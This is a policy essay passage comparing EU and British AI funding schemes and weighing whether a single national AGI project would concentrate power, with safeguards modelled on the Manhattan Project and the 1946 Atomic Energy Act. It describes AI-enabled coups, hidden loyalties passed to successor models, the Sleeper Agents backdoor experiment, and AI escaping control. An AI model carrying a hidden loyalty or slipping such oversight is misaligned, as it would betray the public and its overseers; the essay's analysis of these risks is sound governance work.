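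The fund could invest £10 million in each of 50 companies. Its five priorities include new kinds of foundation model, but it asks for methods that do not need the budgets of the largest cloud companies. The state shares in the profit if a company does well and loses its money if the company fails. A small stake doesn't give the state control over the company's models and may not keep the company British, since a larger American firm can offer to buy out every shareholder.

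The fund's team also runs a procurement scheme, which the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) puts at £180 million. Public bodies describe a problem, and small British companies develop and test a solution. The companies keep the intellectual property. On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first two contracts:

- Arondite gets £3.1 million to let the Ministry of Defence swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems around them.
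- Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models for the government on British machines. It aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

Neither company will train a frontier model under these contracts, but both projects make it easier for a government to change suppliers, which is most of what it needs if a supplier withdraws. At £2–3 million each, they look like good value compared with a national model. The results will depend on whether the systems work outside a trial and whether departments then buy them.

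A British start-up could have the state as its shareholder, supplier of computing time and main customer. That is convenient for the company, but officials may find it hard to cancel a disappointing contract if doing so would reduce the value of the government's shares.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who can apply | What they receive | Who owns the result | When support ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
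| AI gigafactories | Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies | Up to €1 billion (smaller) or €2 billion (larger) for computing time, including national money | The consortium | After the second phase |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Groups led by an EU-controlled company | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity | The weights are open to all | After one year |
| SPRIND contest | Teams based in Europe or Israel | Up to €26.5 million | The team, with some rights for SPRIND | After stage 1, 2 or 3 |
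| RAISE pilot | Researchers | Research grants, training and computing time | Normally the grant holder | With each grant |
| British fund | British AI start-ups | £1–10 million for shares, and up to a million chip-hours | The company, in which the state holds shares | When the state stops investing or sells |
| British procurement | Small British AI companies | A development contract | The company | With the contract |

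Most of these budgets would last a frontier developer only days. At about $1.15 to the euro and $1.33 to the pound, the budgets for the entire SPRIND contest and the RAISE pilot would each cover a little over one day of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter rate of spending. The British procurement budget would cover two days and the British fund six. The computing time in the Commission's prize is equivalent to about four hours. The gigafactories' €10 billion of public money would last much longer, about 15 weeks, but the EU and its members will spend it over several years and on many users.

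This comparison is fair for the Grand Challenge, because the Commission set the goal of beating the state of the art, but not for the British schemes or SPRIND's first stage, which fund early work where a few million can decide whether a company exists.

### Is any of this a CERN for AI?

Von der Leyen said in Paris in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission has since described the gigafactories and its AI-for-science plans in similar terms. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European AI research network CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), accuse it of "playing with words". They list six features that made CERN successful:

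- An international treaty gives it legitimacy and financial stability.
- It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and takes only public money.
- Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
- Its funding is large and lasts for decades.
- People, money and equipment are in one place.
- Scientists come from all over Europe and later take what they have learned home.

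The Commission's schemes fail most of these tests. Private companies will lead the gigafactories, which will be spread across Europe. RAISE has no central laboratory, and the Grand Challenge lasts a year. EuroHPC comes closest to passing, since it is a lasting legal body through which countries pool money for shared machines, but it mainly provides computing time and has no large research staff.

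Hoos and Irgens have campaigned for their own version of a CERN for AI for years, and the researchers they represent would probably benefit from it, but their description of the Commission's schemes is accurate. Copying CERN may not get Europe to the frontier, however. CERN spends roughly €1.3 billion a year, which would cover about two weeks of Anthropic's computing. Its first accelerator started up three years after its founding. If frontier compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow 64-fold in that time. The ban on private money would also rule out the €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract to the gigafactories. A treaty-based laboratory with CERN's budget might do excellent research on AI methods and safety, but it would need far more money to train leading models.

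### Following the money

The EU publishes many large figures for AI, but it is very hard to find out what they cover. Warso and Keseru (2026) tried to trace the spending in *From Frameworks to Factories*, a study for the non-profit Open Future, and found no consistent EU-wide label for it. Among the main budget programmes, only Digital Europe has an objective specifically for AI. Horizon Europe's AI projects are scattered across fields such as health and climate. The regional development funds have spending codes for digital projects in general but none for AI, so a city's chatbot and its broadband cables could be hard to tell apart in the accounts.

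How much outsiders can see of EU spending depends on who manages the money, because disclosure rules differ. The Commission runs some programmes itself, national authorities run others, and the European Investment Bank and its partners handle loans, guarantees and investments in private funds. An investment fund that receives EU money may then buy shares in an AI company, several steps away from the original budget.

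Official figures also mix actual spending with hoped-for investment. The EU's headline target of €200 billion for AI consists of €150 billion pledged by investors and companies and €50 billion that the Commission said it would add. Warso and Keseru found little detail on how the companies' pledges would be allocated or paid out. Their clearest example of the gap between committed and projected money is a European investment scheme for growing technology companies, with AI as one priority among several. Public institutions have committed €1.25 billion to its second round, and the target is a further €15 billion. The projected total investment is up to €80 billion, 64 times the amount committed.

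The gigafactory figures have the same problem. In the original plan, €20 billion was the size of a dedicated fund, which interface expected to cover about a third of each site's building costs. In the 2026 call, €20 billion is the amount private investors are meant to add to €10 billion of public money. Part of the national half of the public money may also come from the EU, because the Commission encourages governments to draw on EU recovery and regional funds for their contribution.

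Warso and Keseru leave out what member states spend from their own budgets, so total spending is even less clear than their study suggests. A common label would help, provided it also separated payments from promises and new money from old. The Commission plans to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. A government can reach such a target partly by relabelling research it already funds, as with the first Genesis package in the United States. Outsiders would struggle to notice this under the present accounts.

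## How would a single national project concentrate power?

The American and European programmes running today leave frontier AI to several competing companies, whereas a single national project would give it to one organisation. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson treat this concentration of power as the main reason not to merge the American companies, since a merger could either increase or reduce racing and theft. They argue that the merged project would have far more power than any company has now, and that the merger would remove much of what constrains the companies.

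### What a merger would remove

A merger would combine the chips, researchers and money of several companies in one project. It would also remove competitors, whose staff are best able to notice wrongdoing. If a company trained its chatbot to steer users quietly towards its owner's political allies, a competitor would have engineers who could find the bias and a commercial reason to publish it. Competing companies also have to convince customers that their models are safe and serve the customer's interests, and a monopoly would be under much less pressure to do so. University researchers could still test the project's public models, but with far less computing power than a competitor would have.

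People outside the project would probably have worse access to advanced AI. Competing developers have a strong incentive to sell good models early and cheaply, because customers will otherwise go elsewhere. A project without competitors could ration its models or keep the strongest for itself. Hadshar and Davidson are mainly concerned with future systems much more powerful than chatbots. An opposition party or newspaper whose systems were years behind the government's would be at a serious disadvantage in any dispute with it.

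The project would also become more closely tied to the executive. Officials will want to work with AI developers however many there are, but the president's attention is limited. The White House could follow every decision at one project, which it can't do at five companies. The project would gain resources that no company has, such as the help of the intelligence agencies, and the president would gain a direct say over the AI. The project and the president would then be less independent of each other and less likely to restrain each other.

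How much power a merger would concentrate depends partly on the project's design. Rules could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, for instance, or to publish its risk analyses. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition, because a government can reverse its own policy, whereas a company that stops competing loses its business. They had not seen a convincing plan for preventing a project that already had enormous power from ignoring the rules.

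### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the worst outcome. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and enough of the population to keep working. If many of these people refuse, an attempt to seize power usually fails.

A recent example is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out of the building. The 190 members who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried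 out their orders half-heartedly.

AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A leader whose AI systems ran the ministries, watched the opposition and controlled the weapons would need very few people to cooperate. The systems might refuse illegal orders, but only if their developers had trained them to, and a leader who controlled the developers could forbid that training. Civil servants are probably easier to replace than soldiers, since office work doesn't require robots. A leader could therefore stop needing the bureaucracy's cooperation well before the army's.

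Hidden loyalties would make a seizure of power harder to see coming. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve everyone but secretly favours one person or a small group. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. There is some evidence that such behaviour can survive standard safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted the behaviour to study it, so the experiment does not show that anyone has built a political loyalty into a real product.

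The last danger is exclusive access. If a handful of people had AI far better than anyone else's, they could use it to plan, persuade and break into computer systems, and nobody else would have the means to respond.

A single project would make hidden loyalties and exclusive access more likely, because no other developer would have comparable models or the expertise to examine the project's models. The number of developers matters less when a government replaces staff with AI, since it can automate its ministries as easily with systems from five companies as with systems from one. But a company could refuse to supply AI for a purpose it thought illegitimate, which a department of the same government would find much harder to do.

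No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on how earlier coups failed and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It applies to company leaders and generals as well as presidents, and a national project would bring all three together.

### The first AGI project as a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill takes the argument beyond one country in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). MacAskill thinks that the first project to build AGI could become the de facto government of the world without anyone planning it. The argument runs as follows:

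1. The project's developers learn how to make an AGI do what they intend, so somebody has to decide what that is. By default, the project's governing board has the final word.
2. The AGI improves itself or its successors so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence.
3. The project uses it to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries, perhaps without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
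4. The board can then decide what happens to everyone. It might give power back, but nobody could make it do so.

This concentration of power depends on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate. The explosion would have to be very fast, last long enough to produce an enormous advantage, and depend little on anyone outside the project. MacAskill calls the scenario speculative and says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an explosion would be. If bottlenecks slowed progress and competitors soon caught up, existing governments could cope with AGI much as they have with other technologies.

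The last condition would be especially hard for an American project to meet. It would need chips from Taiwan, which are made on Dutch machines. MacAskill notes that other countries could threaten to withhold these supplies, or even to go to war, unless they got access to the model. They would have less leverage if the project had already stockpiled enough chips or could soon make its own.

MacAskill thinks a private company is the least likely developer to end up ruling the world. Its government starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. A national project would remove this check, because the government would be on the same side as the developer.

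Even so, if the first AGI project will become a world government, MacAskill would rather have a state in charge than a company. Corporate boards were not designed to exercise political power and have never been tested at it. A chief executive whose AGI was loyal to them personally could ignore the board. If the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are a tiny part of the population. Democracies have at least governed people before, and they have a much better claim to govern. MacAskill also expects that a government would eventually seize a private project anyway, in a hurry and without consulting its allies.

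MacAskill holds these views weakly and only about one scenario, and he says that they leave out many other considerations. They are compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion, because several competing projects may be the best way to keep any one of them from becoming a world government, even if a public project would make a better world government than a private one. In that scenario, MacAskill would most prefer a coalition of democracies, so that the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Belfield similarly argues that an allied project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

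### Private power and its unelected owners

Leaving AI to companies also puts a great deal of power in few hands. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, filed in October 2026, is an example. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single special share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders will split the other 49.9%. According to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

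The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies about 17 billion shares in total, so the founders together own roughly a tenth. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. If most of them can't agree how to use the special share, its vote follows the public's. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

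Another check on Anthropic is a trust whose members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trust elects a majority of the board, and this power does not expire. But the public does not choose the trustees either, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its competitors if the plan fails. If so, a company controlled by seven people is openly pursuing the process that MacAskill fears could give its owner control of everything else.

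Founders control other technology companies besides Anthropic. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to Lichtenberg. This structure usually lets founders keep most of the votes.

Some critics see this as a reason to nationalise AI. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He says every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security or protecting jobs.

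Ackerman is right that nobody elected the owners. But nationalisation would replace several groups of unelected owners with one owner that also has an army, police and the power to tax. Keeping the companies separate after nationalising them would help only a little, because their chief executives would all answer to the same government. The founders of Anthropic can't arrest a critic, and a customer who distrusts them can buy from Google. The protection that competition provides weakens as fewer companies remain at the frontier, and it would disappear if one of them pulled far ahead.

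### Courts, elections and legislatures

Unlike a company, a democratic state has institutions designed to limit its power. Voters can remove a president, a legislature can refuse to pay for a project, and courts can rule the government's actions illegal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a recent test of how well courts limit a government that puts pressure on an AI developer.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic kept its restrictions on weapons and surveillance, so on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic says this treatment has cost it billions of dollars in business.

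Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and the courts split over them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal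 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider bans remain blocked. In October Anthropic petitioned the appeals court again. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

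The courts partly restrained the executive here. They could do so because Anthropic was a separate company with its own money, lawyers and reasons to sue. If the government had already merged Anthropic into a national project, the dispute would have been between officials, and probably secret. An employee who objected could have resigned or spoken out at some personal risk, but would have had no contract with the Pentagon to defend in court. Much of what democratic institutions can do about AI depends on someone outside the government being able to challenge the government's decisions.

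Competition also helped the Pentagon in this dispute, because it had contracts with three other developers and could do without Claude. One company's refusal does not stop a government if another company is willing to help, but it forces the government to ask and gives the public a chance to find out.

These institutions are also slow. The two rulings came about six months after Hegseth's declaration, and the case continues, though courts can issue temporary orders much sooner. American presidential elections are four years apart, and a project could gain a decisive advantage between two of them if AI research accelerated as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects. Congress could use the budget to control the project only while the project needed its money, and a project that sold AI services worldwide might not need it for long. The reply that a state has checks and balances is much stronger if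 progress is slower.

### Would power concentrate anyway?

A merger would add less to the concentration of power if AI is heading for a monopoly anyway. Training runs are becoming more expensive, which should reduce the number of companies that can afford them. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that rising costs lead to fewer projects, not necessarily to one. A second project can cover its costs if total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing AGI.

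For example, if development costs each company $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two equal companies would earn $125 billion each and make a profit, but three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. This is a simplification, because price competition between the two would shrink the market's total value. Competition law also makes it harder for one company to buy up the rest.

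A more worrying possibility is that the leader automates its research and widens its lead over everyone else. Hadshar and Davidson take this seriously, but think supervision and rules on sharing could make it very unlikely. They also do not think the government's interest in national security makes a merger inevitable, since the government can get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships.

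If one company is going to win the AI race even without a national project, the choice is between a private monopoly and a public one, and the case against a national project is much weaker. Hadshar and Davidson agree that it would then be better to start designing a good single project early. The evidence does not yet suggest that one company will win, since several American companies are still close to one another at the frontier.

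### Losing control of the AI itself

Critics say the argument puts too much weight on who controls AI and too little on whether anyone will. Each project that builds very powerful AI adds a separate risk that the AI will escape human control. If a single escape could be catastrophic, fewer projects would mean fewer chances of disaster. A single project would also have no American competitor to rush it.

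Whether one project is safer than five can depend on whether the projects would fail independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, and that the chance of someone seizing power is 15% with one project and 5% with five. If the five projects' failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they all use similar methods, they might succeed or fail together, and the chance would stay at 5%.

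| | Loss of control | Seizure of power | At least one of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One project | 5% | 15% | 19% |
| Five projects, independent failures | 23% | 5% | 26% |
| Five projects that succeed or fail together | 5% | 5% | 10% |

With these numbers, five projects are safer than one if their combined risk of losing control is below 15%. The real figure probably lies between the two extremes, because leading companies use similar techniques but differ in how careful they are.

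Several projects could also reduce the danger. They would make more attempts at solving the control problem, and one success could guide the others. Well-behaved systems might also help contain a dangerous one, whereas if a single project lost control of its AI, there would be no equally powerful system to oppose it. The critics answer that destruction is easier than defence, so a good system might be unable to undo the harm done by a bad one. This disagreement is hard to settle before such systems exist.

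The example also suggests that the best number of projects may be small but greater than one. A second project adds a valuable outside check where there was none, while a sixth adds a much smaller one and still brings its own risk of an accident.

### What would change the verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's tentative verdict is that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Apart from evidence that a merger is inevitable, they name several things that could change their minds:

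- Only a single project could protect its models well enough against theft.
- Regulation could not stop American companies from neglecting safety in order to win.
- China would not speed up much in response, so that a merger really did lengthen the American lead.
- Someone might design a single project that reliably shared access and prevented coups.
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technology, might be so likely that it outweighed the political danger. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping control below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.
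- A good single project might be politically achievable when a good arrangement with several companies was not.

The last of these is hard to assess because both options require a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly run by a few of the president's associates, or it could share its models widely and answer to strong outside supervisors.

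### Where the objection begins

These arguments are about a monopoly, and most public funding for AI does not help create one. The table shows how the three mechanisms apply to different kinds of programme.

| Type of programme | Do competitors survive? | Can outsiders still get the best models? | How much control does the executive gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants, prizes and subsidised computing | Yes | Yes | Very little |
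| Small shareholding without special rights | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Contracts with several developers | Yes | Yes | Some, through the terms of use |
| State laboratory that competes with companies | Yes | Yes | Control of that laboratory |
| Exclusive partnership with one favoured developer | Yes, but they may fall behind | Less certain | A good deal |
| Single national project | No | Only if the project allows it | Nearly complete |

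The objection that a national project concentrates power begins to apply when a state gives one developer an advantage that other developers need but cannot get. The state might reserve scarce chips for that developer or pay for exclusive use of its best models. The objection applies in full once no independent developer could produce a comparable model within a few months.

A project's budget is a poor guide to how much it would concentrate power. The European institute that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would be very expensive, but it would probably spread power more widely by adding a competitor to a market that American companies dominate. A government could create a monopoly for far less money by ordering its companies to merge. It could also create one gradually, without announcing a national project. If the United States repeatedly used its priority powers to favour one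 developer, the others might stop competing even though they were still legally free to do so.

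## What safeguards could limit that power?

A safeguard on a national AI project has to constrain people who may want to get round it, so its value depends on what it would prevent, who would enforce it, and what would happen if the project's leaders ignored it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends seven safety features, based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. The paper assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether the government should do so. The table's last column is mostly inference, because the paper says little about leaders who disobey.

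| Feature | What it would prevent | Who would enforce it | If leaders ignored it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation: duties to report dangerous capabilities, and safe ways to disagree | Bad news getting stuck below the top | Technical staff | Staff could turn to auditors or Congress |
| Pause protocols: danger levels at which work stops | A dangerous training run carrying on | Any staff member for a short pause, the board for a long one | Someone would have to cut off the computers |
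| Board oversight | Leaders training or using a model that experts consider unsafe | Independent experts with legal powers from Congress | Congress or a court would have to act |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Broken safety rules and flattering risk estimates | An inspector general and a separate risk team | A critical report, perhaps to Congress |
| Geopolitics division | Mistakes about rivals' progress, and crises without a plan | An office apart from the developers | Nothing, since it only advises |
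| Verification project | Having no way to check a future treaty on AI | A national laboratory | Nothing, since it only develops tools |
| Automated research plan | AI doing research faster than people can supervise | The board | The same as for board oversight |

The board would have the most power. For example, the project would need approval from a supermajority of the board's members before using a newly trained model internally. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the members much as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If a supermajority meant two thirds, approval would take four of the five votes, so the president's party could not approve a risky step alone.

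A president could undo this safeguard by dismissing board members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the paper also uses as a model, without citing misconduct. If a president removed two objectors from the AI board and left their seats empty, the other three members could pass anything. Congress could prevent this by requiring four votes even when seats are empty.

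The board would also have little say over political uses of the models. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful, and leaves the wider problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. The board could therefore block an unsafe model but would have no clear grounds for stopping a president from using a safe one against opponents.

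### Measuring risk and managing it

The risk monitoring team would report at set checkpoints, such as before and after the main training run and before the project used a model internally. In each report, the team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome, such as losing control of the model, and of catastrophe overall. The board, the safety teams and the project's leaders would decide how to respond.

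The reasoning for separating the people who estimate risks from those who decide whether to proceed goes back to a 1983 National Research Council report, which was mainly about hazardous chemicals. How likely a chemical is to cause cancer is a question of fact, while whether to ban it is a judgement about which risks are worth taking. If the same people answer both questions, their wish to go ahead can bias the estimate. Suppose the monitors estimate a 3% chance of losing control of a new model. A director who has promised the president results by spring would much prefer an estimate of 1%. If the monitors are a separate team, the director has to justify going ahead despite a 3% risk.

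The 1983 report stopped short of recommending separate staffs, because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separation, and suggests weekly joint meetings to maintain communication. A bigger weakness, acknowledged in the paper, is that nobody has a well-established method for estimating these probabilities. Leaders could therefore dismiss a number they dislike as a guess, with some justification. The team would also estimate the risk of serious misuse, but its members would need unusual courage to write down the chance that the president will misuse the model.

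Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the people who track China's progress should not work for the people building AGI, who could exaggerate that progress to justify moving faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had rushed because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress.

A separate audit team would check whether the project followed its safety rules, perhaps under a special inspector general with the legal power to demand records. Such posts are less secure than the law suggests. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

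### A power grab from inside

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for an "internal coup", in which some of the people in charge of the AI use it to seize power. The paper asks for plans as detailed as America's Cold War plan for nuclear war, but says only that the response may require emergency shutdowns or military intervention.

A presidential order to halt the programme could work against a rogue director or a group of engineers. The data centre would have no outside connection, so nobody could switch it off remotely. The president could order a designated member of staff to shut it down, and troops could take the building if that person refused. This safeguard would fail if the president were among the plotters, because the president commands the troops. The planning office might not help either, since Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting it in the Defense Department, which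 also answers to the president.

To guard against abuse by the executive, a shutdown plan would need to give someone outside the executive the legal right to order a shutdown. The plan would have to be public so that soldiers would know beforehand whose orders were lawful. South Korea's soldiers had to work that out in one night in 2024, after the president declared martial law. The plan would also have to cover finished models and their backups, because stopping a training run does not disable a model that has already been trained.

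### Companies that hold the models

A single project could still let other companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a stricter version in which the project would do only the main training and the safety tests, and private companies would do the rest. People outside the government would then have AI nearly as good as the project's own. But if the companies used the models over the internet, the project could cut off their access within hours.

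Handing over the weights is harder to undo. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that, in a world with several developers, the leader should have to sell the others the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra chips. A law could apply the same rule to a single project and its licensees. If chips and methods each contributed fourfold growth a year, effective compute would grow 16-fold a year, and a tenfold gap would equal about ten months of progress. If research sped up, the licensees would get new weights sooner.

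If the leaders stopped sharing the weights, the licensees would notice and would still have the last set they received. But sharing weakens security, because each licensee is another place a spy could steal the weights from.

### Legal limits and people who can sue

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest limiting the project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A ban on keeping revenue is probably the most useful of these, because the project would have to keep asking Congress for its budget. It could still sell access to its models if the income went to the Treasury.

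The Justice Department would normally enforce such limits, but its head answers to the president. Courts can strike down illegal acts, but only after someone with a legal interest sues. If no competitors are left, the licensees might be the only companies with such an interest, which is another reason to have licensees.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Most safeguards depend on someone inside the project speaking up. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve complaints as well as record them. It would be modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical disagreements, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case. The complainant could stay anonymous by having a representative present the complaint, and could appeal.

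The legal protections for people who use such channels had gaps when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025. The federal office that protects whistleblowers said it was "untested" whether existing protections covered dissent channels. Contractors' employees could report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but that is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would do less for an engineer who had discovered a political misuse of the AI, which might not endanger anyone's health, than for one who feared an accident. People who report an abuse of power would need explicit protection.

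### Rules for the AI itself

The project could also publish a list of things its AI must refuse to do for any official, such as helping to cancel an election, spying on judges or hiding its own actions from auditors. A model trained on these rules would apply them to every request, even when nobody was watching. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes a similar instruction to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

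That document covered Anthropic's general models, but some specialised models did not fully fit it. A project's leaders could likewise train a public model with the rules and a private one without them. Outsiders would need to check that the model in use is the one they tested, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anyone alters the weights. Even if the fingerprints matched, the tests might have missed a hidden loyalty.

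### Checks that a government can withdraw

Most of these safeguards face Hadshar and Davidson's objection that a government can reverse its own policies, whereas competition works without officials' goodwill. Competition arguably depends on policy too, since a government that merged the companies has already shown that it can remove competitors. But removing them would probably take a public fight with firms that have money and lawyers, while leaders could quietly stop sending reports to a board.

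Safeguards that the leaders cannot withdraw alone are better. One example is model weights held by other companies, and another could be a lock in the hardware. For checking treaties, Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that need a licence to operate or that block forbidden computations. A domestic law could use the same technology to require fresh codes from both the board and an office of Congress before the project's computers would run. Leaders without those codes would have to break the lock, which is harder than ignoring a letter. In an allied project like the one Belfield proposes, foreign partners could also hold a code.

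No such lock exists yet. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found these mechanisms possible in principle but perhaps several years away, and a more optimistic proposal in which prototypes of a flexible version would take about 18 months of concerted work. A government that wanted one would have to start developing it well before the project became powerful.

### How the Manhattan Project escaped oversight

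The Manhattan Project is a useful test case because it was a secret national project in a democracy with a working Congress and courts. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, five men made most of the broad policy decisions from late 1941: the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, General George Marshall and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Only Stimson ran a government department, so most of the Cabinet had no part in those decisions.

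The War Department first paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 it needed more. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains how congressional leaders put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents.

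Lawmakers who asked questions during the Manhattan Project learned very little. In June 1943, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman began looking into land purchases in Washington state, where the army was preparing to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave the site alone, and Truman agreed. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman did not know the project existed until he became president in April 1945.

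Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was more persistent. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes a meeting that February at which Engel threatened to demand an investigation. By then the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project. But a spending measure was due in the House within days, so he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel eventually got a tour of the Tennessee site as well. The War Department made only small concessions, and only because Congress controlled its money.

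Most Manhattan Project employees could not have raised the alarm, because they did not know what they were building. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes rules that gave each person only the information needed for the job and barred small teams from discussing their work with one another. Managers also split up the blueprints of the plants. This secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies got through, and when Truman told Stalin about a powerful new weapon in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it.

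A national AI project would be harder to hide, but its leaders could still conceal what the newest model can do and who is using it.

### Civilian control after 1945

After Hiroshima the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept atomic energy close to the military. Support for it faded, and Congress passed an alternative by Senator Brien McMahon. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission the weapons, the plants and all the plutonium and enriched uranium. Several of its checks could go into a law on AI:

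- The president chose five full-time commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. The act named the grounds for removing them: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which the president had to renew every year.
- It had to refuse or restrict any commercial licence that might foster a monopoly.
- Courts could review its decisions.
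- It had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". Neither group could have more than five members from one party.

The act also kept the work very secret. Anyone who revealed restricted data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who intended that harm could face the death penalty. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the harsh penalties were a last-minute change, made against the wishes of the project's scientists.

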